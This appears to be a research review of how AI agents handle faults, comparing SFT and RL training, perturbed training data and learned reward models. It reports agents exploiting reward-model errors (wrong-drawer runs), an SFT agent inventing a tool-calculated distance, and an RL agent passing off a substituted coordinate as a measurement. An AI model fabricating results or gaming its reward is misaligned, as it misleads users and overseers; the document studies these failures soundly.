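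Both models had also trained on real failures from one robot platform. On test runs from that platform they were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.806 and 0.797. A developer who tested only on that platform would have had no reason to prefer the model that did much better elsewhere. A reward model evidently doesn't learn to recognise failures in general from real failures in one setting.

Models that predict the outcome of a robot's actions can have a similar defect. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls such a model failure-insensitive if its predictions don't distinguish successful actions from failing ones. As a remedy, the paper proposes further training on perturbed demonstrations, including those that end in failure.

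### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

A reward model can have a low average error and still train a bad policy, because the policy can move towards runs that the model scores wrongly. Suppose a reward model gives correct bookings a score of 0.99 when their true reward is 1, and would give invented confirmation numbers a score of 1 when their true reward is 0. If the test data contain only correct bookings, the model's average error is 0.01. A policy that maximises the model's score would invent a number every time and earn a true reward of 0, the largest possible regret. A booking agent whose reward comes from the airline's database doesn't have this problem, since a missing booking scores 0 whatever led to it.

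*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) found a less extreme case in practice. The paper used Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the simulator supplied the true reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

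A developer could easily have missed this, because the success rate rose and Robometer seemed accurate. It scored a random success higher than a random failure about 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, this fell to 54%, hardly better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the learned reward r(τ) with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial policy π₀, the best policy gives each run τ a probability proportional to

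π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

When the penalty is strong, a type of run becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 overall, so the formula predicts that both will become more common, even though the failures scored lower than the successes.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true reward. In simulation, Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by returning all objects the instruction didn't name to their original positions before Robometer scored the final images. The robot then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer.

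Robometer had trained on failures and mismatched instructions and was given the instruction to open the middle drawer, but it still couldn't reliably tell the drawers apart. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend training on examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. As with the coin, training needs examples that separate the intended goal from a similar one.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. The 4-billion-parameter version of Robometer detected 26% of these setbacks, and the RoboReward model of the same size detected 4%. General-purpose models were much better at detecting drops than placements in the wrong location, which look like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

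Scores for whole runs were more useful. The 10% of runs that Robometer ranked highest were fully completed about twice as often as runs chosen at random. A reward model may therefore be good enough to choose runs for SFT but not to guide RL, where the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

The robustness gap doesn't show whether an agent lost its skill or pursued the wrong goal, since success falls in either case. Langosco and colleagues tested a formal way to distinguish the two in a small grid world. They compared how well they could predict an agent's path by assuming it was heading for some goal or by assuming it was following a fixed policy with no goal. When the goal moved and the agent went to the old location, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was pursuing a goal. When the starting point moved and the agent got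 stuck, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

In practice, a tester can choose perturbations that affect mainly one or the other.

| Change in the booking case | Result if skill is lacking | Result if the goal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The booking tool times out | The agent gives up or repeats a bad call | Often no visible difference, since either flight needs a working tool |
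| The cheapest flight moves from first to third place | The agent makes an invalid call or no booking | The agent makes a valid booking for the first flight |
| Both changes together | The agent makes no valid booking | The agent recovers, then books the first flight |

A control would make the second test more convincing. If the agent books the third flight when the customer asks for it by number, lack of skill doesn't explain why it chose the first flight earlier.

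Several wrong goals may fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, a permeable wall distinguished "go to the wall" from "go right", which an ordinary wall could not do. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so they were following colour more than shape. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have earned the same rewards in training, so either goal could be wrong only relative to what the designer intended.

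Tests like these also have to record what the agent achieved when it failed. Luo and colleagues detected the wrong-drawer problem because they counted those runs separately from other failures. A benchmark that records only whether the right booking exists would give the same score to an agent that crashed and one that competently booked the wrong flight.

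## Does reinforcement learning supply the failures that demonstrations lack?

RL gives an agent practice with its own mistakes, which clean demonstrations leave out. The three views of the failures differ on how much this practice should help.

If the claim is right, an RL agent should do better than an SFT agent after errors like those it caused in training, but not after errors unlike any the environment produced. If clean training is enough because pretraining already teaches the model to handle faults, both agents should handle them about as well as the same model did before agent training. If training doesn't determine which goal the agent learns, the RL agent may notice a fault and respond capably but still do something its developer didn't want.

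### Twelve map tools

Lv and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their agent answers questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. One tool finds a place's name from its phone number, and another finds its coordinates from its name. Each question takes one to six steps. The researchers replaced names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and drew the 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples from separate parts of the database.

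One copy of the model trained for 800 steps with SFT on successful runs. Another trained for 280 steps with RL, using GRPO and a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format. Both trained until they stopped improving and used similar amounts of compute. On unchanged test questions, the SFT copy scored 82.3% and the RL copy 91.4%, compared with 29.3% for the model before either kind of training.

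The researchers then changed the test environment at four levels, which they call perception, interaction, reasoning and internalisation. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after some of these changes. For changes that affect a single tool, it gives the results for the tool that looks up adult ticket prices. Many questions don't need that tool, so the change does more harm on the questions that do than the overall percentage shows.

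| Level | Change at test time | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Irrelevant detail surrounds the question | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | The description of a familiar tool now rules out its old use | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Interaction | The tool returns an error, and another tool could do the job | 20.7 | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Interaction | The tool returns an error that names its replacement | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
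| Reasoning | Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalisation | The task moves to medical registration | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The gap between SFT and RL is widest when the error message names a replacement tool. The RL agent kept 97% of its usual accuracy in that case, while the SFT agent kept only 59%. The RL agent may have done better because it tried the replacement, as its average rose from 2.7 calls per question to 3.2. The SFT agent's average rose only from 2.88 to 2.94, so it rarely made an extra call.

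In one example, a tool rejected a call because its mode setting had changed from 2 to 3. The RL agent repeated the call with mode 3. The SFT agent took the message to mean that one of the two locations was now the "main point", and looked up an unrelated phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that SFT agents learn to ignore feedback because, in clean demonstrations, every observation confirms the action before it. An RL agent, by contrast, loses reward if it ignores an error.

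Lv and colleagues score how readily an agent abandons a failed tool, with 1 meaning an immediate switch. When the error named a replacement, the untrained model scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.72 on the three tools tested. After SFT the scores were 0.12, 0.32 and 0.19, and after RL they were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The model had already learned to follow such messages in pretraining, and clean SFT largely removed that habit while RL preserved it.

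RL did less well when the error included no advice. For all three tools, its score for switching peaked within the first 160 steps and then fell. For the ticket-price tool it ended at 0.15, below the untrained model's 0.58. This fits the earlier argument that an agent gets less practice at repairing errors as it learns to avoid them, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

The RL agent was also more sensitive than the SFT agent to irrelevant detail in the question, so it isn't more robust in general. When the researchers reversed the dependencies between tools, both agents lost about half their accuracy. The documentation stated the new order, but both often acted as if the old one still applied. Practice with its own errors had not prepared the RL agent for this, since the order never changed in training. The untrained model also lost 31% of its accuracy, so part of the difficulty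 comes from the task itself.

Clean training looks better in most of these results if only correct answers count. Both trained models were more accurate than the untrained one in every row of the table. Clean SFT weakened the model's ability to adapt, but it improved performance on the rest of the task enough to raise overall accuracy. The reversed dependencies are a partial exception, because SFT checkpoints from steps 200 to 600 scored between 13% and 17% on them, below the untrained model's 20%.

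Results were similar when Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents. The RL agent again held up better than the SFT agent when tools had new names or an error message named a replacement, and both again did badly when a call returned nothing.

### Answering when there is no answer

Some test questions could not be answered, either because they lacked necessary information or because a tool failed and no other could replace it. The agent should then say that it cannot answer, but the SFT agent did so in only 0.2% of cases after a fatal tool error. Lv and colleagues report limited refusal from the RL agent too.

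The two agents tended to fail in different ways. In one example, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable. The SFT agent gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres and claimed to have calculated it with the tool. The RL agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, said it would assume a distance of about 10,000 metres, and submitted that figure. In another run, the RL agent correctly answered that it couldn't calculate the distance. When a question lacked one of the coordinates, the RL agent substituted a coordinate from the other location and reported the result as a measurement.

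Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT agents fail to register errors, whereas RL agents register them but still prioritise completing the task. Their evidence is mostly case studies, and the contrast is weaker in other tests, where the SFT agent sometimes mentioned an error before inventing a value to get round it.

They trace the RL agent's behaviour to a reward that assumes every task has a solution. The arithmetic supports this. On a solvable question, a well-formatted refusal earns 0.2, while a guess with probability q of being right earns 0.2 + 0.8q on average, so guessing is never worse than refusing, however small q is. Adding unsolvable questions would not correct this by itself, because the developer would also have to reward refusing them. Otherwise, if no answer counted as correct, an honest refusal and an invented number would both earn 0.2, and GRPO would favour neither.

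Nobody tested this explanation by training an RL agent with such a reward. The reward can't be the whole cause, since the model refused only 12.2% of the time before further training. Pretraining had taught it to follow a suggested replacement but had done little to teach it to stop.

Forced completion also fits the view that training does not determine which goal an agent learns. On every solvable question, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is "always give an answer" or "give only answers that the tools support". An agent that recognises the fault and then invents a number is acting on the first goal. For the booking agent, practice with its own malformed calls might teach it to read a timeout correctly without discouraging it from making up a confirmation number.

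### Repairing the demonstrations

If SFT agents fail because their data contain no faults, adding faults to the data should help. Lv and colleagues tested this with a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). By default, 30% of the training examples are altered versions of clean runs, of three kinds:

- Altered feedback: an unexpected message interrupts the run, such as a notice that a value is out of date, and the example continues with the corrective action.
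- Unsolvable tasks: a tool fails fatally with no alternative, and the example ends with a refusal.
- Altered tool descriptions: another model rewrites the names and documentation of the tools.

The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three columns of figures give the change in accuracy under perturbation, in per cent, and the last gives the rate of correct refusals.

| Training data | Familiar tool with a new description | Error names a replacement | Reversed dependencies | Refusal after a fatal error |
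|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Clean runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Clean runs and altered feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Clean runs and unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Clean runs and altered descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| Clean runs and all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

This is the best causal evidence for the claim so far, because only the data differ while the model and the number of training steps stay the same. Training on altered feedback nearly removes the loss when an error names a replacement but barely affects refusals. Training on examples of unsolvable tasks shows the reverse pattern. If more varied data helped in general, all four results would have risen together.

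Some of the added data also helped with changes it didn't contain. Training on altered feedback reduced the loss from the misleading tool description by about 20 points. Training on altered tool descriptions helped with reversed dependencies, although none of those examples reversed an order. Lv and colleagues think this is because the model had learned to read the documentation instead of relying on familiar names.

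Altering more of the data didn't bring further gains. With 20% of the examples altered, refusals reached 90.4% and the losses were 6.9%, 7.7% and 15.8%. With 40%, all four results were slightly worse than with 30%.

The changes in accuracy are relative to a baseline without perturbation, so −50.4 means a fall from 82.3% to 40.8%, or 41.5 percentage points. The figures for the other two accuracy tests don't match the paper's more detailed results, where the loss from clean SFT is 21% to 41%, depending on the tool, when an error names a replacement, and 52% for reversed dependencies. Reinforcement learning probably does reduce the loss, but the size of its effect in those two tests is uncertain.

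The baseline for PAFT is also unclear. After only 200 steps, its changes were +28.6, +26.5 and +22.7. It would be odd if perturbation helped the agent that much. More likely, the changes are measured against the unperturbed accuracy of ordinary SFT at the same step, which was only about 66%. If so, the figures don't show how well PAFT agents do on unperturbed questions.

Lv and colleagues also don't report how often PAFT agents refuse questions they could have answered. An agent that refused after every error would score 100% on unsolvable tasks. The combined data can't have produced anything that extreme, since the agent lost only 5.3% when an error named a replacement. But a bare timeout gives no guidance on what to do next, so a booking agent trained this way might give up when it should retry.

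### Renamed actions before and after training

The experiment with map tools used one model in one setting. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the pretraining argument more broadly by renaming the actions in 16 environments from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym. One version of each environment used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols. The tasks and the effects of the actions stayed the same, and the prompt still described what each action did.

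For AgentGym, four models were tested before and after SFT on recorded agent runs. The table shows scores for two of them in ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The "renamed" columns average the two versions.

| Environment | Model | Untrained, original names | Untrained, renamed | Trained, original names | Trained, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
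| ALFWorld | Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-12B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 53.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-12B | 16.0 | 13.2 | 86.5 | 77.4 |

The untrained models mostly coped with the new names, so the renaming itself didn't make the tasks much harder. In SciWorld, the trained models lost much of what they had gained, though they stayed ahead of their untrained versions. In WebShop, they kept nearly all of it. In ALFWorld, three of the four models did worse after SFT on the original interface than before training once the names changed.

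The trained agents also ignored feedback. In WebShop, one kept using "click" although the environment listed only "find" and "press" as valid actions. In ALFWorld, another kept trying "go to" after repeated messages that the action was invalid. Untrained agents had no reason to expect the old names and almost never used them.

Gu and colleagues measured this preference directly by letting both names work and comparing how often the agent used each. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a higher ratio means a preference for the name used in training. In SciWorld, SFT raised the ratio from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the ratio stayed close to 1. Low values should be interpreted with some caution because the measure adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent that uses neither name also gets a ratio of 1.

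Longer training didn't always make models more sensitive to renaming. When Qwen3-8B was trained for eight passes through a set of recorded runs, its performance with renamed database actions fell at first and then partly recovered. The researchers suggest adding simpler runs that each focus on one tool, to give the model more practice with what each tool does. Agent-FLAN, a model whose training data separate the format of an action from the reasoning behind it, was often less sensitive to renaming. But its scores were already low in several environments before renaming, and in WebShop its score still fell from 46.1 to an average of 6.8.

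Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sometimes lowered scores even when nothing was renamed. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 100 to 32 in both a maze and Wordle. Dependence on familiar names can't explain these drops, so fine-tuning on recorded runs may also weaken skills in other ways.

Together with the results from the map tools, this result weakens the argument that SFT on clean trajectories only adds a tool format to skills from pretraining. The models often had the skill to adapt before SFT, and SFT made them less likely to use it. A renamed action is a mild perturbation, though, because the prompt contains everything the agent needs. The test does not cover faults that leave the agent to work out a response.

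### The algorithm or the data

In a well-known paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued that the training algorithm matters. They took one fine-tuned checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can process images and trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation.

In one task, the model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. In the other, the model follows directions through a city. It used compass directions in training and words such as "left" and "slightly right" at test time. The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also tested changes in appearance by training on black cards and testing on red ones, and by training on New York routes and testing in other cities.

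| Change at test time | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

(The scores for direction words are accuracy per step, and the others are success rates.)

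More SFT reduced performance in every case, and RL improved it. But some of RL's gains are small, and 15% on the card game is still a low score.

The RL training gave the model several attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, the model received feedback from a program on what was wrong. Its next attempt began with the earlier answers and feedback in view, so it practised in states that followed its own mistakes. With a single attempt, RL improved the score under the new card values by 0.48 points. The gain was 2.15 points with three attempts, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten, all with the same amount of computation. This suggests that practice after failure accounts for part of the benefit. But the method uses repeated attempts in testing as well as training, so some of the gain may come from having more tries.

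Chu and colleagues also found that RL failed without any SFT because the base model didn't follow the required format. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. This is what one would expect from policy-gradient training when the policy almost never takes the actions it needs to learn. If SFT removes an agent's habit of retrying, RL may not bring it back.

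Critics question whether the algorithm itself explains why RL generalises better than SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that it does but looks for the reason in the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. It also cites earlier work in which small models trained by SFT on a stronger model's outputs outperformed models trained with RL in reasoning. Lv and colleagues note that the study by Chu and colleagues didn't involve tool use.

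The results with PAFT support the critics. When a familiar tool had a misleading description, the RL agent lost 30% of its accuracy, while the agent trained by SFT on perturbed data lost only 4%. The comparison is uneven, because only the SFT agent had practised with altered descriptions. But it shows that SFT can produce a robust agent if the data contain the right situations, and that RL in a clean environment doesn't make up for their absence.

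It's hard to attribute RL's advantage to failures alone, because an RL agent also learns from text it wrote itself, whereas SFT usually trains it on text from another model or a program. Training on its own text could preserve more of the agent's earlier behaviour, whether or not the runs contain mistakes. A better test would train one agent with ordinary RL and another with RL that discards every run containing an error, then compare them under the same perturbations. *CLEANER* made a similar comparison but did not include tool failures.

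### An agent that reads its own mistakes

Mistakes can also do harm by staying in the agent's history. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies this with a task simple enough to rule out most other causes. The prompt lists common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, made at least one mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

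Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the longer text or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and the largest were almost perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

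Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the next piece of text continues the pattern of its past errors. Pretraining may therefore hinder recovery as well as teach it. The effect also means that the earlier 100-step example understates the number of mistakes. If the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 5% after the first mistake and stays there, it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average instead of one.

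The effect does not seem to occur in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to reason this way were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or to check their answers did not eliminate the effect.

The researchers suggest that RL may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the text. Another explanation they offer is that the software removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to previous answers, and removing earlier history also reduced the effect in ordinary models. The reasoning models may therefore have ignored their earlier mistakes without learning to repair them.

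A model keeping a running total can ignore its history because it can recalculate the total from the words it has received. But after a timeout, a booking agent has to remember that it has already sent a booking request, or it may buy the ticket twice.

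## Does training on perturbed trajectories help with new perturbations?

Developers can add timeouts, misspellings and misleading tool descriptions to training, but they can't anticipate every fault an agent will meet. This training is therefore more useful if practice with some faults also helps with others. Lv and colleagues found that fine-tuning on rewritten tool descriptions also helped when tools depended on each other in a new order, which is a first sign that such transfer is possible. RL experiments check this more directly by leaving a whole category of faults out of training and then testing the agent on it.

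The usual method is domain randomisation, which comes from robotics. The developer picks a distribution p over versions ξ of the environment, and training maximises the average return over them,

J_DR(θ) = E_ξ∼p [ J(θ, ξ) ],

where J(θ, ξ) is the expected return in version ξ of a policy with parameters θ. A roboticist might vary friction, mass, surface textures and sensor noise in a simulator, hoping that the real robot's conditions fall somewhere inside the range. For a booking agent, ξ could cover the spelling of the request, the list of tools and the reliability of each tool. The average leaves out any version that p never produces, so if p includes no timeouts, the agent can get better at handling them only as a side effect.

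### Twenty-two ways to disturb a tool call

Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, the agent has to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. They altered these tasks in 22 ways, which produced 3,522 perturbed tasks. They tied each type of change to a bug report or a published study. One of the bug reports, for example, describes a program that hung because two servers had registered tools with the same name. They used fixed rules, rather than another language model, to check whether each call was correct.

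Across 21 models, the loss of accuracy depended strongly on the kind of change. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average. Extra tools with the same name or a similar purpose usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, a single tool error by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's price or speed by about 40. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. After a tool error, Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points, compared with 29.3 for Qwen3-8B.

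Part of the largest loss may come from how the benchmark defines a correct answer. In two of the six types that involve price or speed, the correct tool has an abbreviated name. One task about a gene mutation offers both "mutation_type.find" and "mut_type.find", and only the second counts as correct, although nothing in the request favors it. No model got more than 22% of the tasks right in either type, and OpenAI's o4-mini got about 11%.

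### One small model with different training

To test domain randomisation, Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One public version, ToolRL, had been trained with GRPO on 4,000 clean tasks, with rewards for the correct format, tool and parameters. The researchers trained another version the same way but perturbed every task. They used 16 of the 22 perturbation types, covering the request, the list of tools, and the information about price and speed. In another version, they left about half of the training tasks clean.

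None of these versions encountered tool errors in training, because this kind of training doesn't run any tools. The researchers also tested a version trained on clean data with SFT. The RL and test tasks came from different datasets.

The table gives each version's accuracy on clean tasks, followed by its robustness gap in percentage points for each category of perturbation.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos and paraphrases | Decoy tools | Misleading price or speed | Tool errors |
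|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| SFT, clean tasks | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| RL, clean tasks | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| RL, half the tasks perturbed | 65.8 | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| RL, all tasks perturbed | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Perturbed training included misleading prices and speeds, and it helped with both. The improvement was largest where a decoy's name implied a low price. For example, the description of a tool called "BookFlight_Budget" might list a higher price than that of "BookFlight". Accuracy on these tasks rose from 19.6% after clean RL to 46.1% after perturbed training. With an abbreviated name and misleading price information, it rose only from 6.9% to 11.8%.

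Training with decoy tools, however, made no clear difference to how the agent handled them, although they made up six of the 16 perturbation types. Including a perturbation in training evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to handle it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to learn to tell decoys from real tools. One of the 32-billion-parameter models in the benchmark performed no worse with decoys present, but its training also differed from the small model's.

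Surprisingly, training on perturbed tasks cut the loss after tool errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points (last column), or by about 27%, even though the training included no tool errors. Zhou and colleagues count this as transfer to a new kind of fault.

The benefit looks smaller when compared with the original model. Before any tool training, the model lost 23.7 points after a tool error, almost the same as after RL on perturbed tasks. RL on clean tasks made that loss larger, and RL on perturbed tasks mostly avoided the increase. On some types of error, RL on perturbed tasks also made the model more accurate than it was originally.

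| Error (accuracy on the next turn, %) | No tool training | SFT, clean | RL, clean | RL, half perturbed | RL, all perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 3.5 | 47.7 | 55.8 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 2.0 | 33.7 | 49.2 | 47.2 |
| Malformed response | 54.3 | 2.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
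| Response in an unexpected format | 35.7 | 2.5 | 38.2 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Average | 37.1 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |

The fully perturbed version scored within about two points of the original model on timeouts, rate limits and rejected credentials, and 5.0 to 9.5 points higher on the other three errors. Overall, it made 49 more correct calls than the original model in 1,194 trials.

The 95% confidence intervals on the gaps are about ±7 points, partly because clean accuracy is based on only 199 tasks. In a more precise comparison, which pairs the results task by task, both perturbed versions had a smaller gap after tool errors than clean RL (p < 0.001). The reported tests don't compare the perturbed versions with the original model. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test tasks. Each version was trained only once, and another run could give somewhat different figures.

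Clean SFT had a much larger effect than any of the RL conditions. The SFT model was almost as accurate as the original on clean tasks, and it lost a typical amount of accuracy to typos, decoys and misleading prices. But after a tool error, it was right only 2.1% of the time. It isn't clear whether it gave up or repeated the call in a form the scoring rules couldn't parse. Either way, training on clean examples removed an ability the original model had. This agrees with the experiment on map tools, where clean SFT made the agent much less likely to abandon a failed tool.

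In another transfer test, Zhou and colleagues held out misleading prices and speeds. After clean RL, the model got 18.8% of these tasks right. Training on typos, paraphrases and decoys raised this to 23.0%, a gain of 4.2 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8). A training set of the same size that also included misleading prices and speeds raised it to 30.3%. Training on only the other perturbations therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading prices and speeds.

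### What the agent does after an error

Zhou and colleagues explain the transfer to tool errors by persistence. They sorted the failed trials into wrong calls and cases where the model wrote text without calling a tool, often advising the user to try again later. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Response after a tool error | RL, clean | RL, all perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
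| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The perturbed version made 140 more calls than the clean one, with 106 more correct and 34 more wrong. Its calls were also slightly more accurate (52% correct against 47%). Most of the gain seems to come from persistence, although nobody tested why typos and decoys would make an agent more persistent. Perhaps perturbed tasks take longer to master, so GRPO reinforces correct calls for longer.

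Repeating a call won't help when a service rejects the agent's credentials as invalid or expired, unless someone supplies new ones. The benchmark gives no credit to an agent that reports the problem instead, which may explain some odd rankings. TL-CodeLLaMA-2, a small tool-calling model, scored highest on rejected credentials with 35.7%, while o4-mini scored 9.5%. Qwen3-8B scored 66.8% after a timeout, close to its clean accuracy, but only 3.5% after rejected credentials. It apparently treats the two faults differently, as a developer would want.

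Rate limits raise a similar problem, since an immediate retry is likely to hit the same limit. Excluding these two types, accuracy averages 46.0% for the original model, 44.1% for clean RL and 51.6% for RL on fully perturbed tasks. This makes the case for perturbed training somewhat stronger on faults where a retry makes sense.

The benchmark scores only the turn after the first error, so it doesn't measure whether the agent goes on to complete a longer task, or the harm done when a retry buys the same ticket twice. In one additional test, the timeout recurred on each retry, up to three times in all. The clean RL agent's accuracy fell from 47.7% with a single timeout to 14.6%. If the agent had been as likely to get past each new timeout as the first, its accuracy would have been about 27%, so it became less persistent as the errors continued. Zhou and colleagues report this test only for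 clean RL, so it is unknown whether perturbed training produces an agent that keeps trying.

### Noise throughout a conversation

Chen and colleagues trained agents on longer tasks, with executable tools and a simulated user who replies. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds noise to both. Noisy users are vague, contradict themselves or include irrelevant details. Noisy tools return errors, truncated answers, misleading information or unnecessary detail. The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generates the noise. The user noise leaves the underlying task the same, so that the agent doesn't lose reward on tasks that have become impossible.

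Training starts in a clean environment. As the robustness gap for a type of noise closes, the program makes that noise harder and adds it to more runs, up to half of them. It scores clean and noisy runs separately.

The results below are average success rates for Qwen3-8B. The "clean RL" columns show GSPO, the variant of GRPO on which NoisyAgent builds.

| Domain | Untrained: clean test | Untrained: noisy test | Clean RL: clean test | Clean RL: noisy test | NoisyAgent: clean test | NoisyAgent: noisy test |
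|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 35.3 | 24.1 | 46.5 | 31.8 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Airline | 27.0 | 23.0 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecoms | 22.6 | 21.1 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Food delivery | 13.8 | 11.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
| In-store services | 15.5 | 8.5 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| Travel | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

NoisyAgent did better on noisy tests than all three clean RL methods that Chen and colleagues tried, in all six domains and for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. It also did slightly better on clean tests every time. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and some of the differences are small, but a consistent lead in 12 comparisons is unlikely to be chance alone. The lead could still depend partly on a lucky training run.

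These results are weaker evidence about new perturbations than those for the 3-billion-parameter model. The test benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, comes from an overlapping team and adds the same two broad kinds of noise as the training, from users and from tools. The agents trained in synthetic environments, so the test tasks were new to them, but no kind of noise was held out of training to test whether the improvement would extend to it.

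The trained agents behaved differently from the persistent agent in the single-turn benchmark. On noisy retail tasks, the untrained model made 13.9 tool calls per task, the clean RL agent 13.7 and NoisyAgent 11.4. On clean tasks, all three made about seven. NoisyAgent also wrote about twice as much text in its answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that it avoids redundant calls and communicates more explicitly. Training with noise can therefore lead an agent to make fewer calls or more, depending on the task. Repeating calls isn't necessarily the best way to find out what happened in a long conversation where an unreliable tool may have given a misleading answer.

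### Why clean RL helped in one case

Clean RL raised success on noisy retail tasks from 24.1% to 31.8%, but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy after tool errors from 37.1% to 32.3%. In both cases, however, it widened the robustness gap. On the retail tasks, the gap grew from 11.2 to 14.7 points, and NoisyAgent brought it back to 11.2. Perturbed training also returned the 3-billion-parameter model's gap after tool errors to about its original size.

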